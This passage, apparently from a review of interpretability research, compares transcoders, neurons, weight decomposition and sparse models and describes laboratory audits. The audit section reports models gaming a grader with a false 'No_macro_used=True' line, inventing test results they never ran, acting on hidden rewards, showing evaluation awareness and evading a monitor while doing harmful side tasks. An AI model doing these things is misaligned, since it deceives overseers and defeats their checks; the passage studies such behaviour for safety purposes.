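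Shabalin and Piotrowski next asked which latents reappear in another training run. They trained pairs of TopK transcoders on that layer with different seeds, and counted a latent as shared if the other run had one with similar encoder weights and a similar output direction. The last column gives the proportion of shared latents that copy a neuron.

| Latents in dictionary | Shared by both runs | Shared and copying a neuron | Share |
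|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 48% |

The paper's abstract says that only neuron features have a stable correspondence with something in the MLP layer, but the table supports a weaker claim. About 90% of the copies reappear, a far higher share than of other latents, but in the largest dictionary more than half of the shared latents are not copies. Shabalin and Piotrowski leave open what those other latents represent. The copies also accounted for only 13% to 25% of activations in these transcoders, so the headline figure of over half depends on who trained the transcoder and how.

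Olah's absolute-value example showed that a transcoder can match a layer's outputs while getting their dependence on the inputs wrong. In a second test, Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the layer's. A Jacobian is the matrix that describes how each output would respond to a small change in each input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The copies alone scored the same, and the remaining latents alone scored about 0.05, so nearly all of this weak agreement comes from the copies. The test covers only very small changes, and the paper does not check whether the other latents predict the effects of larger interventions.

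Training also barely moved some of the other latents. In the TopK transcoders, the encoder weights of latents that did not copy neurons still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to their random starting values, while those of the copies no longer resembled theirs at all. This recalls the partly random dictionaries that scored almost as well as trained ones. The effect was much weaker in a JumpReLU transcoder, where most latents that weren't dead ended up far from their starting directions.

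If a transcoder's encoder is initialized with the neurons' directions instead of random ones, most latents stay close to those directions. The share of latents with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. Very different dictionaries can evidently reach the same loss, so the number of latents that copy neurons in any one transcoder depends partly on its initialization.

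### How neurons compare as a replacement

Shabalin and Piotrowski also repeated the 2025 comparison with one addition. They kept only the strongest neurons and multiplied their summed output by a single trained matrix. In the example with the 1,000 weak neurons, such a matrix could shrink the affected coordinate from 10 back to 1. In effect, the matrix only gives each neuron a new output vector, without changing which neurons are active.

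With this correction, the pruned neurons disturbed the model's predictions less than the transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence, on several models. The transcoders reconstructed the layer's output much better. Adding more trained terms to the pruned-neuron version improved its reconstruction but not the model's predictions, so some of what a transcoder reconstructs seems to have no effect on what the model does next.

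The comparison gives neurons one advantage, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their matrix partly to reduce KL divergence, while standard transcoders learn only to reconstruct the output. The joint report of 2025 found that this kind of training helps transcoders too. The new result shows that neurons need very little repair to make a good substitute, but not that they would beat transcoders that had the same kind of extra training.

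Results on other tests are mixed. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders on the 113 classification tasks described earlier, and neurons matched or beat transcoders at detecting labelled concepts in all eight models. They also found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as latents on the text where a unit is most active, but harder to interpret over the full range of activity. At practical sizes, attribution graphs built from neurons traced less of the answer back to the prompt than those built from Gemma Scope transcoders, but no less than those built from TopK transcoders.

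The clearest advantage of transcoders over neurons is that their latents are more often specific to a two-word phrase. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 such phrases from web text and selected the neuron and the latent that best detected each one. The neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, but a neuron can score well without being specific to the phrase. For example, a neuron for houses can separate sentences that contain "living room" from random ones. The passage on which each selected unit was most active contained the phrase for 75.6% of the latents and almost none of the neurons. Dictionaries therefore contain specific units that the neurons lack. It is uncertain whether the model itself uses these phrases as units, since a transcoder might learn them just because they are frequent in the text.

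A few case studies are consistent with the averages. Earlier work traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Transcoders of that layer have latents that copy these neurons, and removing the copies' contributions reduced the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. However, Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red" using three neurons that each respond to several concepts. Transcoder latents that combine two to four neurons isolate "red" more cleanly. All 13 transcoders are for dense models, in which every token passes through every neuron, but many of the best open models have a different design, called a mixture of experts.

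### Goodfire's case that networks are already clean

In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Goodfire's work covers models with and without experts.

Cammarata's essay of October 2026 begins with InceptionV1, the image model that was the source of the best-known polysemantic neurons. Cammarata had helped to describe one that responded to both cats and cars, and now attributes this to a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. The model's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. When Cammarata retrained the model with newer architectural features, but with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. On this account, the neurons had been hard to interpret because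 the network was badly designed and the tools were weak.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity in language models to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires offshoots of its earlier role as it develops during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would probably call these patterns unrelated.

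In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures are hard to compare with the 1.7% figure from 2023, because the model, the tools and the criterion have all changed.

They also depend on whether weak activations are included. The strongest activations of one neuron are about the Titanic, but weaker ones include other voyages and steam engines. An auditor would record one job for this neuron from its strong activations alone, but might record several after including the weak ones. Considering only strong activations, in small samples, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

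The criterion for "one job" matters as much as the threshold. An automatic tool listed several unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron, but on inspection the neuron was often predicting that "boat" would come next. That interpretation may well be right, but if an auditor can keep looking until an activation makes sense, some arbitrary mixtures will also pass as having one job. Cammarata warns against treating the number as precise, and included it because early reviewers had felt lost without one.

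In the companion paper of November 2026, Tigges and colleagues report firmer measurements on one mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on every token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from values in the top or bottom 3% of its range.

They then grouped each neuron's important activations into modes, according to which earlier units had caused them and which later units they affected. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, one neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for "tornado". Because the modes are defined by connections, the grouping depends less on whether two passages look alike to a reader.

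AI agents experimented on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. But the other passages were random text, so even a description that is much too broad can do well on this test, as with the latent labelled "stop". A harder test was to predict a neuron's value on each token and substitute the predictions for the real values in the model. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. Agents also used the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

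### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

Most research on neurons, including the work that produced the low scores of 2023, examined what activates them. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap studied neurons' outputs in open models, using the J-lens to list the words that each neuron's output vector makes more likely. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the fourth Gospel, which tradition attributes to John. In both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely, but the automatic description of its activating texts does not mention that word.

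In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Neurons could still be polysemantic across contexts, because this figure doesn't count a neuron that serves one purpose in legal texts and another in recipes. The J-lens may also have missed some second concepts. The result is best read as evidence that output vectors are often simple, even where a neuron's inputs look mixed.

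Shone and Dunlap also address the other two old objections. When they moved neurons' outputs to different layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They agree that facts are spread out, since making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

In their second article, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the fine-tuning had introduced. This comparison is a practical benefit of a fixed list of parts, because autoencoders trained separately on the two models would not have matching latents. They also studied models trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing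 it.

### Criticism of the return to neurons

The most detailed reply to Goodfire is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by a pseudonymous group, inneratom-ai (2026). The group points out that Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model, and applies the same limit, a 2.9% rise in loss, to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters.

Larger models needed more neurons per token, though these made up a smaller share of their total. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other dense families tested, though only 1.4-fold in Granite. A complete description of what a model does on one token therefore gets longer as models grow, even if each neuron in it is easy to understand.

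This is consistent with Arora and colleagues' circuit of 200 neurons, which accounts for one preference between two verb forms, with all other neurons held at their average values. The 286,000 neurons preserve every prediction on ordinary text with the others set to zero, which is a larger disturbance. Both numbers are also hard to compare with the few hundred latents of a cross-layer transcoder, which meet a different standard because the transcoder's replacement model often predicts a different word from the original model.

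inneratom-ai also recalculated Goodfire's own figure. Tigges and colleagues had kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router chose, or 7.8%, but left one further expert, which is active on every token, untouched. Including that expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share it needs to 12%.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because it sends each expert only some of the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not repeated this check on the model Goodfire used or tested the 90% estimate.

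According to *Media Monitor*, researchers quoted by MIT Technology Review mostly doubted that much follows from Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

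Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% conflict less than they appear to. A label describes when a neuron is active and perhaps what it writes, but not how hundreds of thousands of neurons and the attention layers together produce an answer.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that in AlexNet, an older image model, neuron-based explanations captured less of the network's function than explanations based on principal components, and were harder for people to interpret. This may not hold for newer designs, since part of Cammarata's argument is that architectures have improved. But this dependence on architecture is also a reason for caution about commercial models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), otherwise a friendly response to Goodfire, notes that nobody outside the laboratories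 knows whether the methods apply to models whose designs are secret.

### Splitting the weights into components

Even if every neuron had a single function, neurons would cover only the MLP layers. One step of a computation might also use several neurons, or only part of what one neuron does. In weight decomposition, researchers instead look for components in the weights of both attention and MLP layers, and a component can span several neurons or include only part of what one neuron does.

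Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They write the network's weights as a sum of components, each the size of the whole network, and train these components to meet three conditions:

- they add up to the original weights;
- the network needs only a few of them on any one input;
- each is simple, in the sense that its matrices have low rank.

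A matrix of rank one, the simplest kind, reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output. For example, one can split a small weight matrix into two such pieces:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the input (1, 1), the whole matrix gives (4, 4), all of it from the first piece. For (1, −1), it gives (2, −2), all of it from the second. If no other inputs occur, every input needs only one piece. Splitting the matrix into rows, one per output unit, would not achieve this, because both inputs use both rows.

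The best split depends on the inputs as well as the weights. If the only inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1), splitting the same matrix by columns would be better, and neither of the pieces above would appear. A decomposition found with one collection of texts may therefore not suit another.

The method scores each component's importance for a given input by multiplying the component by the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. It then runs the network with only the highest-scoring components and penalises any change in the output. On small artificial networks, this recovered mechanisms that the researchers already knew. For example, it found a separate component for each feature in the network that compresses five features into two numbers. But storing many copies of a whole network takes a lot of memory, training was sensitive to its settings, and gradients can give inaccurate estimates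 of which components matter.

Later in 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey addressed these problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They split each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces, which take much less memory. In place of gradients, small additional networks learn to predict each piece's importance $g$ on a given input, from 0 to 1. At every training step, the method multiplies each piece by a random number

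$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r$$

where $r$ lies between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays fully on. A piece with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1, and the output must stay the same whichever it is. In the example, the second piece has importance 0 on the input (1, 1), because the output is (4, 4) at any strength. A further penalty lowers the importance values, so a piece keeps a high one only if the network really needs it.

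This is a demanding test because switching off any combination of the unneeded pieces has to be harmless, not only switching off all of them. The new method recovered the known mechanisms in artificial networks more accurately than its predecessor and worked on slightly larger networks.

Christensen and Riggs adapted it to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025). They recovered a known two-step mechanism in a tiny model and found pieces of GPT-2 Small that corresponded to concepts such as golf and basketball. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) extended weight decomposition to the four-block language model with 67 million weights described at the start. Cammarata reports looking at neurons in models with trillions of weights. Weight components add up to the model's actual weights, so they have a better claim than transcoder latents to be parts of the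 model, but so far researchers have tested them far less on models that people use.

### Training a model to be readable

All the methods described so far analyze ordinary models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights, leaving about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many units.

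"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" (Gao et al., 2025) trained models on Python code with most of their weights held at zero, then tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, it looked for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could still do the task with every other unit fixed at its average value. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well.

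One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The circuit works as follows:

1. An early MLP layer has one neuron that is active on any quotation mark, and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark.
3. The same head copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes.

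A reader can follow every step from input to output, which is rarely possible with a pruned attribution graph. The ablation test also applies to the original units and weights, so its results don't depend on a replacement model being faithful.

Making the weights sparser gave smaller, more readable circuits but worse predictions at a given model size. Larger models improved both, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of similar ability, partly because current chips handle scattered nonzero weights badly.

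A readable small model also doesn't explain an existing large one. The OpenAI team therefore trained "bridges", layers that translate activations between an ordinary model and a sparse one. In early experiments, they changed an interpretable unit in the sparse model, translated the change, and got some of the expected effects in the ordinary model. But a bridge is a trained approximation, so it raises the same doubts about faithfulness that training a sparse model was meant to avoid.

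## Which methods laboratories and researchers use

Outside researchers can read activations only in open models, and much of their work uses dictionaries that others have trained. AI companies can also look inside their own commercial models before release. Anthropic describes some of these studies in its system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that it publishes with each new model.

### Ready-made dictionaries for open models

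Training a dictionary from scratch takes a lot of resources. Storing every layer's activations for a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes, even for a Llama model with about a billion weights, according to the joint review of circuit research that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduced in 2025. Researchers can avoid this storage by generating activations in small batches as they train, but downloading a finished dictionary such as Gemma Scope is still much easier.

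Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, also lets users build attribution graphs in a browser. Users had built more than 7,000 by the time of the review. The site runs circuit-tracer, the library Hanna and colleagues developed through Anthropic's fellows programme. The research group EleutherAI released another library, and Goodfire built one for internal use.

Circuit-tracer at first supported two small models. The documentation of a later version, published from a copy of the project, lists transcoders for five model families.

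| Model family | Developer | Sizes covered (weights) | Type of transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Google | 2 billion | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 270 million to 27 billion | Per-layer |
| Llama 3.2 | Meta | 1 billion | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 600 million to 14 billion | Per-layer |
| GPT-OSS | OpenAI | 20 billion | Cross-layer |

All of these are open models. The contributors to the joint review had worked with small open models, and found that the behaviours they could study were often less interesting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

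In their review, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath expect interpretability to need a patchwork of methods rather than a single one, much as biology uses different models for molecules and for whole organisms. They suggest first observing a language model's behaviour, then forming a hypothesis with autoencoders or attribution graphs, and finally testing it with probes and interventions. They think existing tools can answer many important questions, and that more researchers should use these tools to study models instead of refining them.

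The review also warns that attribution graphs could mislead such users. Earlier work suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition show a lookup table of latents for particular combinations of inputs, rather than a helix. Finding the model's general method of addition also requires comparing the graphs of many different sums.

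### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

Google DeepMind has supplied many of these public dictionaries, but in March 2025 its interpretability team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It did so partly because autoencoder probes performed worse than ordinary ones in its experiment on harmful intent, though Smith and colleagues write that they would not have changed course because of that result alone. Other groups had also reported negative results on probing, steering and unlearning. The tasks on which autoencoders had clearly outperformed the alternatives were mostly narrow, such as recognising regular expressions, a notation for searching text.

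Smith and colleagues argue that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods. They give little weight to any single failure, because nobody knows which tasks suit autoencoders best. They concluded that autoencoders and related methods, including transcoders, were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and might never do so. They also suspected that the field had invested too much in these methods.

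The team planned to keep using autoencoders, especially to debug unexplained behaviour, and still saw value in research on their known faults. It cited Matryoshka autoencoders as an encouraging example, because a fairly small change to the loss had greatly reduced absorption. The team planned next to compare different versions of a model, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before they answer.

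Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 later in 2025. This does not contradict the March decision, which was about research to improve the method. The release shows that a laboratory can doubt a tool's long-term promise and still use a great deal of computation to provide it to others.

Smith and colleagues were more positive about linear probes. They had not expected probes to do so well on harmful intent, and saw many practical ways to use them to monitor the most advanced models with little computation. A probe needs little extra computation because the model has already computed the activation. Classifying it takes one multiplication per dimension, typically a few thousand, while a model with nine billion weights needs roughly nine billion multiplications to process each token. They were predicting what probes could do, not describing a system in use.

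OpenAI has also worked on more than one approach, with its GPT-4 autoencoder in 2024 and its weight-sparse transformers in 2025.

### Anthropic's audits before release

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to trace the model's Russian answers to faulty training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked at five conversations that each switched to a different language. In all five, the NLA descriptions named the right language early and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian example, the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed vodka to champagne. The faulty data are the best evidence because anyone with access can check them without trusting the NLA.

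In one task, a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was told not to use macros, a kind of reusable code. It used one anyway and added a line that read "No_macro_used=True". In the audit of the model, NLA descriptions suggested that this line was meant to trick a grader, although the model's output never mentioned a grader.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied similar behaviour in Opus 4.6. They asked the model for a random odd number, but gave it a system prompt with a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the NLA's description of one token in the system prompt so that even numbers incurred a penalty, and steered the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. This made the model give odd numbers more often than steering in a random direction did. The edit did not ask for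 odd numbers, so this is better evidence than the earlier rhyme experiment, where the edited description contained the word "mouse" and steering might simply have made that word more likely. The researchers caution that the model's behaviour on this prompt was brittle.

Anthropic also used interventions to study evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* (Yalvaçer) reports that Anthropic's researchers looked for signals in the activations that the model had recognised a test without mentioning it in its output. They then suppressed these signals to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

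By September 2026 Anthropic had automated much of this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes the following procedure:

1. Monitoring of the model's behaviour flags some transcripts as concerning.
2. An investigator based on Claude reads each transcript with an NLA at hand, and looks for places where the model's internal state seems to differ from what it wrote.
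3. Claude groups the findings into patterns of behaviour.
4. People review the groups.

In one pattern, the model complied with a request it seemed to regard as a test of whether it would refuse. In another, it appeared to have decided on a harmful action before writing out its reasoning about whether to take it. Anthropic had found similar problems in earlier models and did not consider any of them a sign of significant misalignment.

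The card details two examples. In the first, the model spent many simulated months talking with a user who had become dependent on it. It behaved well and kept encouraging the user to see a therapist, but the NLA described the conversation as a graded exercise. In the second, the model wrote a new computer opponent for a browser game and reported that one version won decisively "in my runs", although it had no tool for running code. The NLA's descriptions of its activations at that point said that the model had never run the test and was inventing the result.

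A reader can tell from the second transcript alone that the result was false. The NLA's output also describes the model as knowing this, but the verbalizer could have inferred that from the text the activations represent. It could likewise have inferred from the text that a long and rather artificial conversation looks like an exercise. Anthropic does not report what the investigator would have found without the NLA, so it is hard to know how much the NLA contributed.

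The procedure started from transcripts that already looked concerning, so it did not search for hidden problems in conversations that looked fine. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, not the version that Anthropic released.

This analysis takes up about four of the card's 49 pages on alignment. Most of the other evidence is about behaviour. In the main behavioural audit, for instance, AI investigators ran about 4,100 investigations of each model. The check for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities, also used only transcripts.

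Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents also appears to rely on text. In one set of tests, agents had instructions to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. The monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, with the prompt Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 16% to 17% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in about 25% when the monitor could not. A probe might catch some attempts that such a monitor misses, but the tests did not include one.

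The alignment assessment is one of four arguments in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for the conclusion that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The other three concern experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause misalignment, and the way Anthropic trained the models in question. One limitation the report lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

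Evaluation awareness seems to be increasing. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and an investigator with interpretability tools again reviewed the audit transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge gave 43% of them a score of 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. A score of 6 is supposed to mean that the awareness influenced something the model did. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much, so readers cannot tell how far to discount the audit results.

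NLAs have not replaced Anthropic's other methods. Anthropic writes that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs taught it a great deal but "don't speak for themselves", which helps explain why it gave its automated investigator an NLA. For Opus 4.6, its researchers used an attribution graph to check what the NLA suggested about the rigged calculator. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend this order, using NLAs to form hypotheses and more demanding methods to test them. Research on autoencoders also continues. In Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026), members of its fellows programme present a new variant and call autoencoders "a valuable tool".

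### Common tools and agreed standards

Researchers can share a tool without agreeing on how to use it or what its results mean. Circuit-tracer's default pruning thresholds are the ones that Ameisen and colleagues called arbitrary.

The settings also do not determine which parts appear in the graph. For Gemma 2 2B, users can choose per-layer transcoders, a cross-layer transcoder with 426,000 latents or one with 2.5 million. Two people can therefore trace the same prompt through the same model with the same program and get different latents. They may also get different explanations of the output, as Lange and colleagues did when this model continued a software licence with "sell".

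Measures of evaluation awareness vary even within Anthropic. The rule for Opus 4.6 counted a response as aware if any of 50 descriptions referred to a test, which makes it sensitive to small error rates. If 1% of descriptions wrongly mentioned a test, independently of one another, the share of responses wrongly counted as aware would be

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

The rule counted fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations, so such errors must be very rare on that kind of text. They could be more common on text that resembles an exam. For Mythos 5.2, the judge scored whole transcripts and looked for an effect on the model's actions. The 26% that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.6 on a coding benchmark and the 43% for Mythos 5.2 therefore measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show how much awareness has grown.

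In the September card, Anthropic explains its choice of method by referring to the Opus 5 card and its own paper on NLAs. It cites no outside standard for examining a model's internals, though it also mentions a separate framework for complying with Californian and EU rules on advanced AI.

An outside evaluator may not be able to use the methods in the preceding sections, because they all need a model's activations or weights, and an API normally returns text but not activations. Before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, assessed whether the model could automate AI research. It had API access and some information from Anthropic, including answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. This was enough because METR could judge the model's abilities from the work it produced.

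## Arguments over whether one correct decomposition exists

The methods described so far often give different lists of parts for the same model. Better methods could settle the matter only if a correct list exists. The argument that one does has three premises:

1. a model computes with a definite set of features;
2. each feature is roughly a direction in activation space, and only a few are present at once;
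3. training a dictionary with the right objective can recover those directions.

### The case for a definite set of directions

When independent searches find the same parts, that supports the view that one correct decomposition exists. Many algorithms, applied to different collections of photographs, learn dictionaries of much the same striped patterns from small patches of natural images, and cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to similar patterns. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, take this as a hint that such features may in some sense be canonical. The evidence from language models is weaker, because common latents tend to reappear across training runs but many rarer ones do not.

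As for the second premise, a later layer can read a direction with a single dot product, so directions are a convenient way to pass information between layers. Researchers have also found many directions with predictable effects on the output, including some that affect whether a chat model refuses a request. Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind's interpretability team accepts both points in the 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, which otherwise criticizes the argument.

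### When a sparse dictionary is unique

A mathematical result supports the third premise. Suppose every activation combines at most $k$ of $m$ feature directions. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that, under certain conditions, only one dictionary of $m$ directions can rebuild every activation from at most $k$ entries, apart from changes to the order and scale of those directions. A little noise in the activations causes only a proportionate error in the recovered directions.

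One condition is that two different combinations of up to $k$ features never give the same activation. The three arrows at 120° meet this condition only if one feature is present at a time, because A and B at strength 1 together give the same activation as C at strength −1. Almost every dictionary meets the condition if the activations have at least $2k$ dimensions, so 768 dimensions would allow up to 384 features to be present at once.

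The data requirement is much heavier. The theorem guarantees a unique answer from

$$N = m(k-1)\binom{m}{k} + m$$

suitably varied activations. For 1,000 features with at most ten present, that is about $2 \times 10^{27}$. An earlier theorem, in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011), used about $7 \times 10^{47}$. OpenAI trained its GPT-4 autoencoder on $4 \times 10^{10}$ tokens. These numbers are sufficient rather than necessary, so far fewer activations may be enough in practice.

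The data must also separate the features. For each feature, no other feature may be present every time it is. Language breaks this rule constantly, because a text about a greyhound is always about a dog. Suppose an activation contains "dog" at strength 3 and "greyhound" at strength 1. A dictionary with those two directions rebuilds it exactly. So does a dictionary with "dog" and the sum of the two directions, at strengths 2 and 1:

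$$3d + g = 2d + (d + g)$$

If "greyhound" never occurs without "dog", two different dictionaries can rebuild every activation with equally few entries, and no amount of data would show which is correct. Feature absorption appeared in a toy model where one feature likewise occurred only with another.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove a uniqueness result that does not require knowing the number of features. A rival dictionary may split a feature into finer pieces, but the two must otherwise nearly match. The proof instead requires a stricter limit on how often features co-occur. With $n$ features, the share of one feature's activations that also contain any other given feature must be far below $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1% for 10,000 features. In a test with 256 features, where $1/\sqrt{n}$ is about 6%, the share of features that their autoencoder recovered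 fell sharply as co-occurrence approached that level.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an autoencoder can recover all the features when they are so rare that hardly any activation contains more than one, but autoencoders for language models typically use dozens of latents per token. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 analysis that found that the objectives of sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders have more than one solution, though they caution that such results do not mean every trained dictionary must fail.

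### Trying to meet the conditions

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) set the more modest goal of having separate training runs produce nearly the same dictionary and activate nearly the same latents. They prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable latents, because with some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the activations equally well using different latents. They also prove that runs will nearly agree if the reconstruction is accurate, the data are varied enough, and the latents active on any two inputs are all close to perpendicular.

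They then changed the TopK design step by step to bring it closer to these conditions and trained each version several times on Pythia 160M, with 40 active latents per token. The last column is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| Design | Reconstruction error | Similarity of matched latents | Overlap in active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
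| Negative strengths allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Also a penalty on overlapping directions | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Also an encoder that works in several steps | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

An overlap of 0.40 means that two runs share about 23 of their 40 latents on a typical token. Allowing negative strengths raises this to about 31. The last design had an overlap of 0.997 on the simpler of two artificial datasets, but on the real model it was slightly less stable than plain TopK. Nelson and colleagues attribute this result to the training process. Another possible explanation is that real activations are not sums of a few entries from a fixed list.

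Another option is to change the language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work that trains a model further together with an autoencoder. The training keeps the dictionary's directions close to perpendicular, so that each activation has a unique description. That description fits the altered model, and the original may work differently.

### Circles and curves

Some features seem to need more than one direction to represent them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. A feature for a place's latitude and longitude could be reducible, because the two can vary independently. A circular feature is irreducible because each coordinate restricts the other. For example, on a circle of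 radius 1, if one coordinate is 1, the other must be 0.

Researchers grouped similar latents from autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, then examined the activations reconstructed from each group. In these activations, the days of the week and the months formed circles in calendar order, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. Their interventions indicate that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to do arithmetic with days and months.

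Engels and colleagues revise the linear picture rather than reject it, because a circle still lies in a plane. In their version, an activation is a sum of a few features, each of which may occupy a line, a plane or a space of slightly higher dimension. There could still be a definite set of features, with the plane for weekdays as one unit, but an ordinary dictionary would not list that plane. The sparsity penalty leads to many latents around the circle, because one latent pointing straight at a day incurs a smaller penalty than two that combine to reach it.

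Defenders of dictionaries can reply that these latents cover the curve closely. Twelve latents spaced 30° apart leave no point more than 15° from the nearest one, so a single latent misses at most 7% of the point's squared length. With 36 latents, it misses less than 1%. But different training runs can place the latents at different angles, and even if every run found the same ones, the model might not use them as separate parts.

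Tiling makes more sense if the model stores seven separate days. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found evidence that it does. They drew a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days in Llama 3.1 8B and steered along it in equal steps at layer 2. The effects on later layers were small near each day and large between days.

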